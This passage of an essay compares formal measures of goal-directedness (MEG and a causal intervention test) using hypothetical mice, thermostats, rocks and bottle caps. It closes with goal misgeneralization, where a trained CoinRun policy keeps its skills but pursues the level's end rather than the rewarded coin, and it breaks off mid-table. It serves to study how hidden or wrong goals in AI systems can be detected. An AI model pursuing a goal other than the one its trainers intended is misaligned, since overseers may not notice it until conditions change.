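The first modeler finds that the designer would draw a different blueprint if people measured temperature on another scale. The second modeler leaves out the blueprint and finds that a change of scale would lead to a different thermometer, so the procedure labels the thermometer as the decision. The third leaves out the readings, and the procedure labels the thermometer as the goal, or utility. In general, if a model omits a utility, the procedure labels the variables that directly affect it as utilities, and if a model omits a decision, it labels the variables that the decision directly affects as decisions.

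The three results are compatible because they describe the same process with different parts left out. But the choice of variables can also make the procedure miss an agent. A modeler who recorded only the thermometer would find none, since the procedure needs at least two variables to detect that one mechanism responds to another. Kenton and colleagues warn that the level of detail in a model may affect whether their method finds an agent.

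Abel and colleagues take this to mean that whether a system counts as goal-directed depends "entirely" on the choice of variables, which is too strong. The rock in the pipe will not change shape when the pipe gets wider, however the modeler describes it. The answer could change only if the model included somebody who chose the rock to fit, and that would be a different system.

MacDermott and colleagues make a similar concession about MEG. They recommend thinking of it as the *evidence* a set of variables provides about a policy's goal-directedness, and add that a lack of evidence does not necessarily mean a lack of goal-directedness.

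### Agreement within a frame

Two testers who agree on the mouse's decision, its options, the environment and the utility function must calculate the same MEG, so the result is not a matter of opinion. The mouse that gets the cheese four times out of five scores 0.19, even if the tester thinks it absurd to speak of a mouse's desires. Similarly, two testers who use the method of Kenton and colleagues with the same variables, runs and interventions must draw the same graph, apart from errors in measurement. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper about human override of AI systems, answers the worry that goals are only interpretations by arguing that a formal measure makes the interpretation explicit and relative to candidate objectives.

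Some disagreements are also about facts. Tom Everitt and colleagues proposed a recommender system that earns its reward from the clicks that a model of the user predicts, not from actual clicks. They concluded from their causal diagram that the system would have no incentive to change the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that this depends on where the user model came from. If its makers trained it on past users' clicks, a change in how people respond to recommendations would change the model's predictions and therefore the system's policy. The original diagram fits whether or not the model was trained this way, so two observers using it could disagree about the system's aims. They could settle their disagreement by finding out how the model was built.

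The comparison with physics, the source of the term "reference frame", partly supports this reply. A passenger who walks forward at 1 meter per second in a train moving at 30 meters per second has a speed of 1 relative to the train and 31 relative to the track. Both speeds are objective, and anyone can convert one into the other. Abel and colleagues offer no conversion rules for agency, but MEG has at least two partial ones.

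Adding a variable to the set of targets can never lower the highest score over all utility functions, because every utility function of the old targets is still available. A low score for one set of targets therefore doesn't rule out a high score for a larger set that contains it.

The second is a theorem of MacDermott and colleagues. If the system's decisions are connected to the targets T only through some other variables S, then

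MEG_T ≤ MEG_S.

For example, suppose a mouse makes two moves, and whether it gets the cheese depends only on where the mouse and the cheese are at the end. The mouse must then score at least as high for the final positions as for getting the cheese. This is because any utility function of whether it gets the cheese can be replaced by its average value given the final positions, which ranks the mouse's policies in the same way. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that a system directed at next week's outcomes must also appear directed at tomorrow's, so a tester doesn't need to look far ahead to find evidence of a goal.

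These rules do not identify a best frame. Adding variables never lowers the score, but if the tester records everything, the system's actions are among the targets and every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. The tester therefore has to leave something out, and has to choose what to omit based on what they want to know.

Kenton and colleagues also advise that a modeler should know how to measure and change each variable, and that each variable's possible values should cover every case without overlapping. The value of one variable should not logically rule out any value of another, as it would if "the mouse is on the left" and "the mouse is on the right" were separate variables. These rules exclude many bad models but leave several good ones.

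### Behavior in new conditions

Even if observers agree on a frame, a useful description may explain less than it seems to. Many warnings about advanced AI predict that a system will do something new and harmful in conditions nobody has yet observed, because it has the wrong goal. If "it has this goal" means only that the goal has predicted the system's behavior well so far, the statement summarizes past behavior and gives no reason to expect the goal to keep doing so. In CoinRun, "it wants the coin" and "it wants to reach the right-hand end" described the first program equally well while the coin stayed at the end.

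One answer is to require a description to predict behavior in new conditions too. This is reasonable, but attributing a goal then becomes a forecast, which needs its own support. That might come from experiments under varied conditions or from knowledge of how the system works. If we know that a mouse learns from the results of its movements, we have some reason to expect it to adjust when the ice changes. A MEG score of 0.69 on the old ice does not justify that expectation. The method of Kenton and colleagues supports such forecasts better than the score does, but only for the changes that the tester tries, unless we accept their theorem's assumption of optimal play.

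Similar assumptions appear in work on inferring goals from experiments. Arghal and colleagues cite a result by Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh (2016) that an observer who can design environments and watch an agent in them can, in principle, identify its goal. The result requires that the observer sees everything relevant and that the agent maximizes its utility perfectly and generalizes perfectly to new environments. Arghal and colleagues consider these assumptions unlikely to hold for agents built from language models. The assumption of perfect generalization also presupposes what the observer wanted to find out, which is whether the agent would pursue the same goal in a new environment.

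Rajcic and Søgaard prefer to study behavior without attributing goals. They propose putting AI agents into realistic simulations with other agents and watching for features such as persistence and sensitivity to norms. They concede that people's use of such agents keeps changing, so a simulation of current conditions may poorly predict behavior under future ones. Researchers who avoid attributing goals therefore still have to explain why behavior in the simulation should carry over to conditions they have not simulated.

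## Which measure captures varied means: a worked comparison

The two families of measures are easier to compare on animals whose rules the tester already knows. This comparison uses three hypothetical mice, each starting on the middle square of a row of three. A piece of cheese lies on the right-hand square with probability q and on the left-hand square otherwise. Unlike the mouse on ice, these mice can see the cheese before they move, and they don't slip.

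- The reflex mouse always goes right.
- The follower goes to the side where it sees the cheese.
- The learner does the same, but it also learns from the results. If somebody swaps its controls, so that the movement that used to take it left now takes it right, it finds out over several runs and starts making the opposite movement.

Neither MacDermott and colleagues nor Kenton and colleagues studied these three mice. The results below come from applying their published definitions to them.

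### Scores toward the cheese and toward the right

The utility is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. The follower and the learner always go to the cheese, so both have the maximum MEG of log 2, about 0.69, whatever the value of q.

The reflex mouse gets the cheese only when it happens to lie on the right, which is a share q of the runs. A prediction that it goes to the cheese with probability p on either side therefore gives its moves an average log-probability of

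q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p),

which is highest when p = q. Subtracting the score of a uniform guess gives

MEG = log 2 − H(q), where H(q) = −q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q).

At q = 0.9, this is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.37.

Suppose the tester suspects that the mouse just wants to be on the right, and sets the utility to 1 if it ends up there. The calculation is the same with the mice's roles reversed. The reflex mouse does what this goal predicts in every run, while the other two do so only when the cheese is on the right, which happens in a share q of runs.

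| | q = 0.5 | q = 0.9 | q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflex mouse, toward the cheese | 0 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| Follower and learner, toward the cheese | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Reflex mouse, toward being on the right | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Follower and learner, toward being on the right | 0 | 0.37 | 0.69 |

If the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, the scores completely separate the reflex mouse from the other two. If it is always on the right (q = 1), all three mice get the maximum score for both goals, so the score does not distinguish a reflex from a goal. One program's training in CoinRun is a real example of the second case, because the coin was always at the right-hand end.

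The follower scores the same toward the cheese at q = 0.5, where it often has to change direction, as at q = 1, where it never does. Moving the cheese lowers the score of a mouse that doesn't vary its means, but doesn't raise the score of one that does. This is because MEG compares a goal with random movement, and a reflex is no more random than the pursuit of a goal. Orseau and colleagues instead compare a goal with a mechanical rule, but their method also needs the cheese to move, because it gives a tie at q = 1.

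MEG also cannot describe a mouse as having a reflex. It gives the reflex mouse the maximum score for the goal of being on the right. That goal would correctly describe a mouse that liked the right-hand square and would find another way there if its usual movement stopped working. The reflex mouse would not look for another way, but that never shows up in the recorded runs.

Mice that behave differently can get the same middling score. A mouse that wants cheese but errs one time in ten, whichever side the cheese is on, has a MEG of 0.37 toward the cheese, the same as the reflex mouse at q = 0.9. Toward being on the right, the clumsy cheese-seeker scores 0.22 and the reflex mouse 0.69. A tester should therefore compare scores for several candidate goals. Merging the candidates into one set of targets doesn't work, because if the tester records both the final square and whether the mouse got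 the cheese, and allows any utility function of the two, then "always right", "always left", "toward the cheese" and "away from the cheese" all get 0.69.

Short records make this problem worse. At q = 0.9, there is about a 35 percent chance that the cheese is on the right in all of the first ten runs. A tester who computed the reflex mouse's score toward the cheese from such a record would get 0.69, although the true score is 0.37. In general, MEG reflects changed circumstances only to the extent that the recorded runs include them.

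### The same mice under the intervention test

Kenton and colleagues' procedure is to look for changes that the mouse's policy responds to. Changing q is the obvious test, but it has no effect on the policies of any of the three mice. The reflex mouse ignores the cheese. The follower and the learner can see it, so "go to the cheese" is the best rule whether the cheese is usually on the right or the left. The mouse on ice couldn't see the cheese, so it had to respond to q by choosing the more likely side.

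Kenton and colleagues prove a general version of this, using a criterion that Koller and Milch developed for games. Under the procedure's five assumptions, an agent's policy responds to how a variable works only if knowing how it works would tell the agent more about its payoff, given its observations and its action. A mouse that sees the cheese would learn nothing more about its payoff from knowing q. How the mouse's movements work does matter, because it determines which movement leads to the cheese.

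The tester therefore has to swap the controls and give each mouse enough runs to learn. The learner switches to what used to be the wrong movement. The follower keeps moving as it did before and now ends up on the side without the cheese every time. The reflex mouse keeps making the movement that used to take it right, and now goes left.

To find out the learner's goal, the tester can change the conditions for success, for example by feeding the mouse only on the square opposite the cheese it sees. The learner learns to go there. If the tester then carries it to a random square regardless of which way it heads, it no longer has a reason to respond to where the food is. The arrow from the feeding rule to the learner's policy is therefore terminal, and the procedure labels the learner's movement as a decision and getting the food as its utility. For the follower and the reflex mouse, the procedure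 draws no arrow into the policy. It therefore identifies only the learner as an agent and puts the follower in the same class as the reflex mouse.

This verdict seems too strict, since the follower does turn toward the cheese, but relabelling the variables does not change it, at least in this case. Following MacDermott and colleagues' objection about labels, the tester could leave the cheese on one side for many runs at a time and treat its location as a mechanism, so that the graph gains an arrow into the follower's policy. But the follower would still turn toward the cheese if its movements made no difference, so the arrow is not terminal and the procedure still finds no agent.

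Recomputing standard MEG after the swap doesn't separate the follower from the learner once the learner has relearned. The follower now always avoids the cheese, but MEG counts reliable failure as highly as reliable success, so both score 0.69. The learner's score drops only during relearning, reaching zero when the learner is right half the time. The signed variant does separate them, because the follower's score changes to −0.69 and the learner's returns to 0.69.

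Neither measure fully covers the varied-means condition. The intervention test detects a response to changed consequences, but it doesn't distinguish a mouse that tracks the cheese from one that ignores it. MEG, computed under normal conditions, detects a response to changed circumstances but gives the same result for the follower and the learner.

### When the cheese loses its value

How a tester changes the value of the end depends on the mouse. For the mouse on ice, moving the cheese changed which square was worth reaching. For a mouse that sees the cheese, moving it changes only the situation, because the end is still to get the cheese. To change the value of that end, the tester has to make the cheese itself less worth having.

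One of the biologist E. S. Russell's rules for directive activity, which appear in the Nature Institute's *Goal-Directed Activity in Life*, is that reaching a goal ends the action that leads to it. For example, a rat that has satisfied its appetite for a certain food normally takes no more until it needs it again. Suppose a mouse is hungry in half of its runs. It goes to the cheese when hungry and wanders left or right at random when full. A second mouse goes to the cheese every time, hungry or not.

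The second mouse has a MEG of 0.69 toward the cheese. The first gets the cheese in three runs out of four, so it scores log 2 − H(0.75) = 0.13. This score is low partly because the tester's utility function ignores hunger. If the utility is 1 only when the mouse gets the cheese while hungry, the first mouse scores 0.35, the average of 0.69 for hungry runs and 0 for runs in which it wanders. But the second mouse also scores 0.35 for that goal, and the second mouse's best score over all utility functions of hunger and cheese is still 0.69.

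The mouse that stops seeking cheese when it is full correctly gets a lower MEG score, because its random wandering provides no evidence of a goal. But a tester who wants to know whether a mouse responds to the value of its end should look at which utility function fits best, not at the size of the score. The best fit is "cheese when hungry" for this mouse and "cheese" for the mouse that keeps seeking it when full.

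The outcome of the intervention test depends on how the modeler represents value. Suppose the model includes a variable for how well nourished the mouse is, and the tester arranges for the cheese to make the mouse ill. One learner might give up the cheese, as Adams and Dickinson's rats pressed less for food that had made them ill. The procedure would then label nourishment as the utility and getting the cheese as a means. Another learner might keep seeking the cheese and finding new ways to reach it when the learner's controls change. The procedure would then label getting the cheese as the utility. This second learner fails the test of changed value, but the failure shows only that its goal is the cheese, not nourishment.

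Hunger that comes and goes is harder to classify. If the modeler represents it as an ordinary variable that the mouse can sense, the mouse could respond with a fixed rule, "if hungry, go to the cheese; otherwise, wander". This rule is more elaborate than the follower's, but if the mouse can't revise it when its controls change, the procedure still puts it in the same class as the reflex mouse. A system can therefore respond to changed value or changed circumstances without being able to cope with changed consequences.

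### What James, Braithwaite and Nagel would say about the follower

The two measures disagree most clearly about the follower mouse, so what would the philosophers have called it?

Braithwaite would probably have said that it has a goal, because it reaches the cheese wherever the cheese is. Its failure after the swap would not count against it, since he doesn't require a system to correct itself. MEG gives the same result as long as q is not too close to 0 or 1. His criterion and MEG also give the same result for the reflex mouse. If the row had ten squares instead of three and the mouse could keep going, it would end up at the right-hand end from any starting point. Its behavior is plastic with respect to being at that end, like the marble's with respect to the bottom of the bowl, and its MEG for that goal is maximal.

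James would have required a stricter test. The follower goes straight to the cheese on whichever side it lies, but iron filings also fly to a magnet on whichever side it lies, and they don't have minds. Romeo differs from the filings in what he does when something is in the way, and the three-square row has no room for an obstacle. James would have wanted a longer board, with a barrier between the mouse and the cheese and a way round it. A follower that only pressed against the barrier would be behaving like the filings, which press against a card placed over the magnet.

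James's barrier does not exactly match the intervention test either. Suppose a mouse's fixed rules include "if there is a barrier ahead, go round it". It would reach the cheese in the longer board and behave as Romeo does at the wall, but it would not relearn anything if its controls were different. James's comparison of Romeo with the filings requires a change of *path*, whereas Kenton and colleagues require a change of *policy*, and a sufficiently detailed rule can produce new paths without changing. James's other examples are harder for such a mouse, because the frog that has lost a foot has to manage with a body that no longer works as before. A frog whose spinal cord contained a rule for amputations would pass, but James's physiologists would probably have thought such a rule implausible.

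For Nagel, the answer is a matter of degree. Moving the cheese would take the follower away from its goal state if nothing else changed, but the follower compensates by changing direction. Swapping its controls would also take it away from that state, and it doesn't compensate. It is therefore directively organized toward the cheese over the range of places where the cheese can lie, but not over the range of ways its controls can work. The learner is directively organized over both.

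Patrick Suppes's *Review of Ernest Nagel, Teleology Revisited and Other Essays* adds that Nagel requires independence only within the normal range of the variables' values. The follower meets this requirement, since nothing in physics stops a mouse from going left when the cheese is on the right. Nagel does not apply the same limit to the disturbances a system has to overcome. The limit is therefore no reason to disregard a reversal in the effects of the mouse's leg movements, even though such reversals are rare and cheese often turns up in new places.

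The defense works for prediction, since "it wants the cheese" predicts very well what the follower will do in an ordinary kitchen. It works less well for explaining a particular movement, because the follower would have made the same movement even if it had led away from the cheese. Where the movement leads does not help explain why the follower made it, unless one goes back to whatever gave the follower its rule.

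Bennett's *Cognitive ethology* gives a formula that covers both kinds of change. Following Charles Taylor, it starts from an "instrumental property": an animal is A/G if its situation and construction mean that it will soon become G if it does A. Explaining the animal's behavior by a goal G requires that, for *any* action A, the animal reliably does A whenever it is A/G and physically able to do A.

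The reflex mouse breaks this generalization when the cheese is on the left. It is then *situated* so that going left would get it the cheese, but it goes right. The follower keeps to the generalization wherever the cheese is, but breaks it when somebody swaps its controls. It is then *constructed* so that its old movement for going left would get it cheese on the right, and it doesn't make that movement. So by this standard, too, the follower doesn't have the goal, or has it only as long as nobody alters how it is built.

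Taken literally, the formula also excludes the learner in the first few runs after the swap, when it could already get the cheese by making the opposite movement but hasn't found this out yet. Kenton and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring the policy only after it has stopped changing. This is sensible, but it makes the verdict depend on how long the tester is willing to wait. In practice, a follower that would need a million runs to relearn is hard to distinguish from one that never would.

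### A lever between the mouse and the cheese

The measures also treat intermediate goals differently. Suppose a mouse can either press a lever or do nothing. Pressing is the only way to get cheese, and it works eight times out of ten. The mouse always presses. Someone watching might wonder whether it wants the cheese or likes pressing levers.

The mouse can affect the cheese only through the lever, so by MacDermott and colleagues' theorem about intermediate variables, its MEG toward the lever must be at least as high as its MEG toward the cheese. If cheese is worth 1, a pressed lever is worth 0.8 on average and an unpressed one is worth 0. Every policy then has the same expected utility whether utility is assigned to the cheese or to the lever, so both utility functions predict the same behavior, and the mouse scores 0.69 for each. MacDermott and colleagues call the lever a "pseudo-terminal"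 goal, which is a means that can't be distinguished from an end by its score.

A means can even score higher than the end it serves. Suppose the mouse can press a left lever, press a right lever, or do nothing. Both levers deliver cheese, and the mouse always presses the left one. The goal of getting cheese predicts each lever with probability one half, so it scores log 3 − log 2 = 0.41. The goal of having the left lever down predicts every press, so it scores log 3 = 1.10. A tester who took the highest-scoring goal to be the final goal would conclude that the mouse cares more about the left lever than about the cheese, even if it presses that lever only because it is nearer.

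The theorem applies only when the intermediate variable is the only link between the decision and the result. The follower's position fails this condition because the location of the cheese affects both which way the mouse goes and whether it succeeds there. So although the follower has to be on the right to eat cheese on the right, at q = 0.5 it has a MEG of 0.69 toward the cheese and 0 toward being on the right. MacDermott and colleagues point out that an agent may want an intermediate variable to take different values in different circumstances, and then it need not seem directed at that variable at all. This doesn't happen with the lever, because the mouse always wants it down.

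The intervention test uses the same lever. The tester first changes how the lever works, for example by making it respond to a pull instead of a push, and checks that the mouse adapts. Because the mouse's policy responds to the lever's mechanism, the graph gets an arrow from the mechanism to the policy. The tester then cuts the lever's link to the cheese, so that cheese arrives half the time whatever the lever does, gives the mouse time to learn this, and changes the lever again. A mouse that wanted the cheese now has no reason to learn how to operate the lever, but a mouse that likes levers still learns to push or pull as needed, so the arrow is terminal only for the mouse that likes levers.

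Informally, the question is whether the mouse stops pressing when pressing no longer brings cheese. The formal test checks whether the mouse still *responds* to changes in the lever. Kenton and colleagues assume that an agent breaks ties by a fixed order. Once the cheese no longer depends on the lever, pressing and doing nothing are equally good for a mouse that wants only cheese, so it will keep pressing if pressing comes first in its order. A real mouse that wanted only cheese should stop, since pressing takes some effort. But the assumption shows why continued pressing is ambiguous on its own. It could come from a love of levers, a tie or a habit. Changing how the lever works separates the first from the other two, since only a mouse that loves levers will change its movements to keep the lever down.

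Computing MEG after cutting the link could give a similar result. Every mouse would score zero toward the cheese, because none could affect it any longer. A cheese-seeker that wandered about would also score zero toward the lever, while a lever-lover that kept pressing would score 0.69. But MEG's definition does not require the cut, and the mice have identical scores on the runs recorded before it.

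### Why dropping a failed means matters

Most of the classic examples, such as Romeo scaling the wall and the frog using its other foot, emphasize finding a new means. But the varied-means condition also requires a system to stop using a means that no longer leads to the end, which is at least as informative.

Bennett's generalization requires the animal to do whatever would lead to G, but doesn't cover what it does when an action would *not* lead to G. A frantic mouse that constantly presses levers, scrabbles at walls and runs in both directions would satisfy it. Whenever some action within the mouse's power would get it cheese, it does that action, because it does everything. The mouse isn't a counterexample to Bennett, who offers the generalization as a necessary condition for explaining by goals, not a sufficient one. But it does show that being able to produce the right action in every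 situation isn't enough. The action has to depend on whether it would work, so the animal must also refrain from it when it wouldn't.

The same point applies to the amputated frog. When it keeps waving its right stump in the air, it is failing to drop a means that no longer works. Before the operation, nobody could have known whether the frog would switch feet or keep waving, because the right foot did the job either way.

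Making a means stop working also shows what the end was. As long as pressing brings cheese, a mouse with the goal of pressing and a mouse with the goal of getting cheese will make the same movements, so watching them can't show which goal each has. Once pressing brings nothing, the two mice should behave differently. To apply James's claim that the end is fixed and the means vary, one has to know which regular outcome is the end. It is the outcome that the system keeps adjusting its behavior to bring about even after the tester stops that outcome from leading to anything it normally leads to.

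A system may be slow to drop a means for reasons unrelated to its goals. The mouse may not have noticed that the lever has stopped working, or it may have learned that broken levers sometimes start working again. If the lever used to deliver cheese only once in fifty presses, thirty presses without cheese are weak evidence of a change, because a working lever would produce such a run more than half the time. A tester who saw the mouse still pressing at that point could not conclude that it cared about the lever for its own sake.

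## Where the verdicts part on simple devices

Like the follower mouse, a thermostat responds to what it senses but never learns what its commands do. Suppose a room is too cold half the time and too warm the other half. The thermostat senses which and sends "heat" or "cool" to a machine that can do both. The utility is 1 if the room ends up comfortable and 0 otherwise. The thermostat always sends the right command, and no other policy does as well, so its MEG toward comfort is log 2, or 0.69 nats, the maximum for one choice between two options. MacDermott and colleagues did not score a thermostat or the other devices below, so the figures come from applying their published definition to simple models.

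Suppose an electrician crosses the wires, so that "heat" cools the room and "cool" heats it. The thermostat follows the same rule as before and makes every cold room colder. Its MEG is still 0.69, but the signed variant falls from 0.69 to −0.69. Nothing inside the thermostat has changed, so the change in sign comes from the wiring. A correctly wired device built to make people uncomfortable would also score −0.69 on the signed variant.

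Kenton and colleagues consider nearly the same case, a heater that someone has altered so that it cools. An existing thermostat will not adapt to the change, so by their definition it is not an agent. It was not an agent before the change either, because the definition concerns what the thermostat would do if the heater were altered. The two measures therefore disagree about a thermostat that is working normally.

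### Where the thermostat ends

Kenton and colleagues do find an agent if the system also includes the process that created the thermostat. Designers who had known about the altered heater would probably have built a different thermostat, so this larger system adapts. Kenton and colleagues admit that having to consider a device's origins may seem inconvenient, but they think it is important that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

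MEG gives the same verdict on the larger system. The designer can choose among four rules: always heat, always cool, heat when it is cold, or heat when it is warm. Only one rule is best for each wiring, so a designer who knows the wiring and picks the best rule scores log 4, or 1.39. If she learns that the wires will be crossed, she picks the opposite rule and still scores 1.39, even on the signed variant.

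The procedure seems to find the goal of the thermostat's designer, not the thermostat's own. Suppose she works for a company that sells more thermostats when its customers are comfortable. To find her final goal, the tester breaks the link between comfort and sales, perhaps by having a government buy a fixed number of thermostats regardless of quality. If she cares only about sales, she no longer has a reason to respond to changes in what customers find comfortable, so the procedure labels sales as the utility and comfort as a means. If she cares about warm homes for their own sake, she still responds, and the procedure labels comfort as the utility. She could have built the same thermostat in either case. If the larger system's goal were also the thermostat's, two identical devices would have different goals, and one device's goal would be sales.

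The same reasoning applies to anything people make. A designer who knew that people were taller would have built a higher chair, so a chair and its designer together also count as an agent. But including the designers hides the difference between a thermostat, which responds to the temperature, and a chair, which doesn't respond to anything.

Kenton and colleagues claim only that the combined system is an agent. That system is the right one to study for predicting how next year's thermostats will differ if heaters change. But someone whose living room is cold because the thermostat is miswired needs to know about that particular thermostat.

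A householder who notices the cold will call the electrician back, so a system that includes both the thermostat and the householder adapts even without the designer. The boundary could instead be drawn around the thermostat, its wires and the heater. The system's action is then the warm or cold air rather than the command, so crossing the wires damages the system itself, much as amputation changed James's frog. To change what the action leads to, the tester would have to alter something further out, such as the ducts, so that running the heater fills the room with cold air. The thermostat would fail this test as well. Widening the boundary changes the verdict only when it takes in something that learns, such as the householder.

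Drawing the boundary tightly around the control unit creates a different problem, because the unit on its own is not directed at temperature in particular. Dennett points out that the same unit, attached to other sensors and machinery, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train.

Alex Flint, an AI researcher, defines an optimizing system as a part of the universe that moves predictably toward a small set of target configurations. Kenton and colleagues note that this definition leaves open which part of the system is the agent and which is its environment. Flint suggests looking for redirectability, which is roughly whether changing one part would point the whole system at a different target. Turning a thermostat's dial, for example, gives it a new target temperature. Kenton and colleagues reply that it isn't clear how to use this idea to identify decisions, since intervening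 on almost any variable changes the outcome. Opening a window, for example, also changes the room's temperature.

### A rock of the right size

Kenton and colleagues criticized the method of Orseau and colleagues with the example of a rock that happens to block a pipe. The same rock is a problem for MEG. If the model allows the rock only one size, its MEG toward a blocked pipe is log 1 = 0. If the model allows ten sizes, only one of which blocks the pipe, and the rock has that size, its MEG is log 10 = 2.30, more than three times the thermostat's score.

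The score depends on the share of possible sizes that would block the pipe, not on how finely the modeler divides them. With a hundred sizes, ten of which block the pipe, the best prediction gives each of those ten a probability of one tenth, and the score is again log 100 − log 10 = 2.30. Including everything from pebbles to boulders makes the share smaller and the score higher.

Part of the problem comes from treating one rock as a policy. If floods wash rocks of all ten sizes into pipes equally often, the size is random and MEG is zero. A tester who looks only at the blocked pipe mistakes a chance fit for a policy. MEG is also zero if the same rock meets pipes of ten different widths equally often, because it then blocks one pipe in ten, no more than a rock of random size would. The intervention test excludes the rock without sampling across rocks or pipes.

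MacDermott and colleagues say that the tester starts from a *hypothesized* set of decision variables. The figure of 2.30 therefore measures how strongly the rock's size would indicate a goal of blocking the pipe if the size were a decision. It doesn't test whether the size is a decision.

### Bottle caps and livers

The AI researcher Daniel Filan raised the same problem for definitions of optimization in *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018). He worried that programmers might unknowingly train a system that does its own optimizing, and he wanted a definition they could check against the source code. Under one common type of definition, a system optimizes an objective to the extent that the objective is achieved much better than it would be if the system didn't exist or did something random. A bottle lid, an example Filan credits to Abram Demski, keeps water in the bottle much more reliably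 than no lid or a lid with a hole, so it would count as optimizing for water in the bottle. Filan thinks the lid is "just a rigid object designed by some optimiser".

Filan did not find the lid decisive, because a definition could exclude anything that is simpler to describe as a rigid object. His liver is harder to exclude because it is a complicated system. If it behaved very differently, he would die and earn nothing, yet it seems wrong to say that the liver optimizes his bank balance.

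MEG has the same weakness, since it also compares a system with random behavior. A lid that could have been either intact or punctured scores 0.69 for keeping the water in. If a liver could behave in ten ways, only one of which keeps its owner alive, it scores 2.30 for his survival. It also scores 2.30 for his bank balance, provided that he has more money on average when alive. One reader of Filan's post suggested that the liver is better described as optimizing health, because its effects on income pass through health. MacDermott and colleagues' theorem about intermediate variables partly supports this, because it guarantees that health scores at least as high as income, but here the two scores are equal.

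Another reader proposed that lids and livers are "downstream from an optimizer", which assigns the goal to whatever made them. Filan replied that on this definition his liver would be downstream from an optimizer of his income. The same difficulty arises with the thermostat whose designer cares about sales, since it would be downstream from an optimizer of sales.

A third reader imagined a superintelligent bottle cap with manufacturing arms, dedicated to staying on its bottle. It would stay on in far more environments than an ordinary cap, including hostile ones. This is close to the varied-means condition, but not quite the same. An ordinary cap keeps the water in whether the bottle is standing or has fallen over, but it does so by staying in place in both cases, and it does not put itself back if someone unscrews it.

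In a later note, Filan describes the opposite failure, an optimizer that such definitions miss. He is playing Go to win, unaware that one of the best players in the world is standing behind him, ready to take over if he plays badly. Removing Filan would improve his side's chances, but he is not trying to lose. Suppose he wins six games in ten by playing sensibly, and his side would win nine in ten if he played badly. If those are his two options and he always plays sensibly, his MEG toward winning is 0.69, but the signed variant gives −0.69, as if he wanted to lose. The intervention test does better because it gives him a chance to find out about the stand-in. If he only wants his side to win, he will then start playing badly on purpose.

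Filan concluded that a good definition should refer to the internal details of the algorithm. In a later review of his post, he wrote that nobody had developed one, as far as he knew.

### Is a low-grade goal a refutation?

According to Orseau and colleagues, Dennett describes the thermostat as the simplest artifact that can sustain the intentional stance. He thinks it is a mistake to look for a line between systems that really have beliefs and desires and systems that are merely convenient to treat that way. He imagines Martians so intelligent that they can predict human society from its physics, without attributing beliefs to anyone. They would see people as we see thermostats. Our behavior would still contain the patterns we call beliefs and desires, even though the Martians would not need them to predict it.

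Anyone who accepts this has little reason to see a problem in saying that a thermostat has a goal. Nagel's directive organization also comes in degrees, and every attempt to exclude marbles and pendulums has had problems. The research wiki page *Defining optimization* includes even simpler cases. It counts attractors, the states toward which a system settles, as optimizers, and treats agents as the more interesting class.

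The objection is that MEG gives the thermostat the maximum score rather than a low one. That maximum is only 0.69 nats for one simple choice, but the score grows with the number of choices. A thermostat that takes a reading every minute, with the room equally likely to be cold or warm each time, scores 1,440 × log 2, or about 998 nats, in a day. A chess player who finds the only best move 40 times in a row, with 35 legal moves each time, scores 40 × log 35, or about 142. Dividing by the number of choices puts the chess player ahead, with 3.56 against 0.69, but it also puts the rock ahead of the thermostat. Dividing by the maximum makes all three equal. None of these versions puts the rock at the bottom, the thermostat in the middle and the chess player at the top.

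The thermostat's high score counts against reading MEG as a scale of how sophisticated a goal is, though MacDermott and colleagues don't claim that it is one. The score makes sense as a measure of evidence, because a day of correct commands leaves almost no doubt that the thermostat is not choosing them at random. The rock's score is a more serious problem, because it amounts to 2.30 nats of evidence for a goal that hardly anybody would attribute to a rock.

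Some simple devices also pass the intervention test. A thermostat with one extra bit of memory could reverse its commands whenever the last one made the room less comfortable. If its wires were crossed, it would recover after a single bad reading, so it fits Kenton and colleagues' short definition of an agent without any help from a designer. People who refuse to credit an ordinary thermostat with a goal are unlikely to credit this one with a goal either.

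Nagel's approach, which asks what changes a device can compensate for, gives a more sensible ranking. An ordinary thermostat compensates for a cold night or an open window. If the heater breaks, it keeps signaling for heat and never lights the fire instead. It adjusts when someone changes the target on its dial, but it keeps heating an empty house, where the warmth benefits no one. The rock and the cap don't adjust to any of these changes. The last three columns of the table give the three readings of the varied-means condition.

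| Device | MEG | Intervention test | Changed circumstances | Changed consequences | Changed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | 0.69 toward comfort; with crossed wires, 0.69 unsigned and −0.69 signed | Not an agent | Yes, for changes in temperature | No | Only through its dial |
| Thermostat with one bit of memory | 0.69 toward comfort | Fits the short definition of an agent | Yes, for changes in temperature | Yes, for crossed wires | Only through its dial |
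| Thermostat and its designer | 1.39 toward comfort | Agent | Yes | Yes, if the designer knows in time | Yes, if the designer knows in time |
| Rock with one possible size | 0 | Not an agent | No | No | No |
| Rock with ten possible sizes | 2.30 toward a blocked pipe | Not an agent | No | No | No |
| Bottle cap, sound or holed | 0.69 toward water staying in | Not an agent | No | No | No |

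## Where the verdicts part on frozen reinforcement-learning policies

A network trained by reinforcement learning to play a video game varies its means far more than a thermostat does. It can take in an image of the screen at every step, jump over moving enemies and finish levels it has never seen, so an optimality measure may score it very highly. But once training stops, its parameters no longer change, so it will turn the same image into the same button presses even if the buttons start doing something else.

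Kenton and colleagues hold that a trained policy is generally not an agent, because if someone reversed the game's buttons, the policy would change only through retraining in the altered game. They count the whole training process as the agent.

The verdict resembles the one on the thermostat and its designer, except that here nobody writes the rule. The trainers specify a reward, and training finds a policy that earns it. The policy may therefore pursue something other than what the trainers rewarded, and they may not notice as long as conditions stay the same.

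### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues were the first to demonstrate this, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They trained a network for 200 million steps on 100,000 randomly generated levels of CoinRun, the game that Ward and colleagues also used. The player has to avoid enemies and obstacles on the way to a coin. Touching the coin ended the level and earned 10 points, the only reward. During training the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall.

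Langosco and colleagues then stopped the training and put the coin in random places. The network still got past the obstacles to the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin. They call this goal misgeneralization, in which a system keeps its abilities in new conditions but behaves as if it were pursuing a different goal. They distinguish it from a capability failure, in which the player dies or gets stuck.

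They found the same pattern in three other tasks.

| Task | Rewarded in training | Change in the test | What the frozen policy did |
|---|---|---|---|
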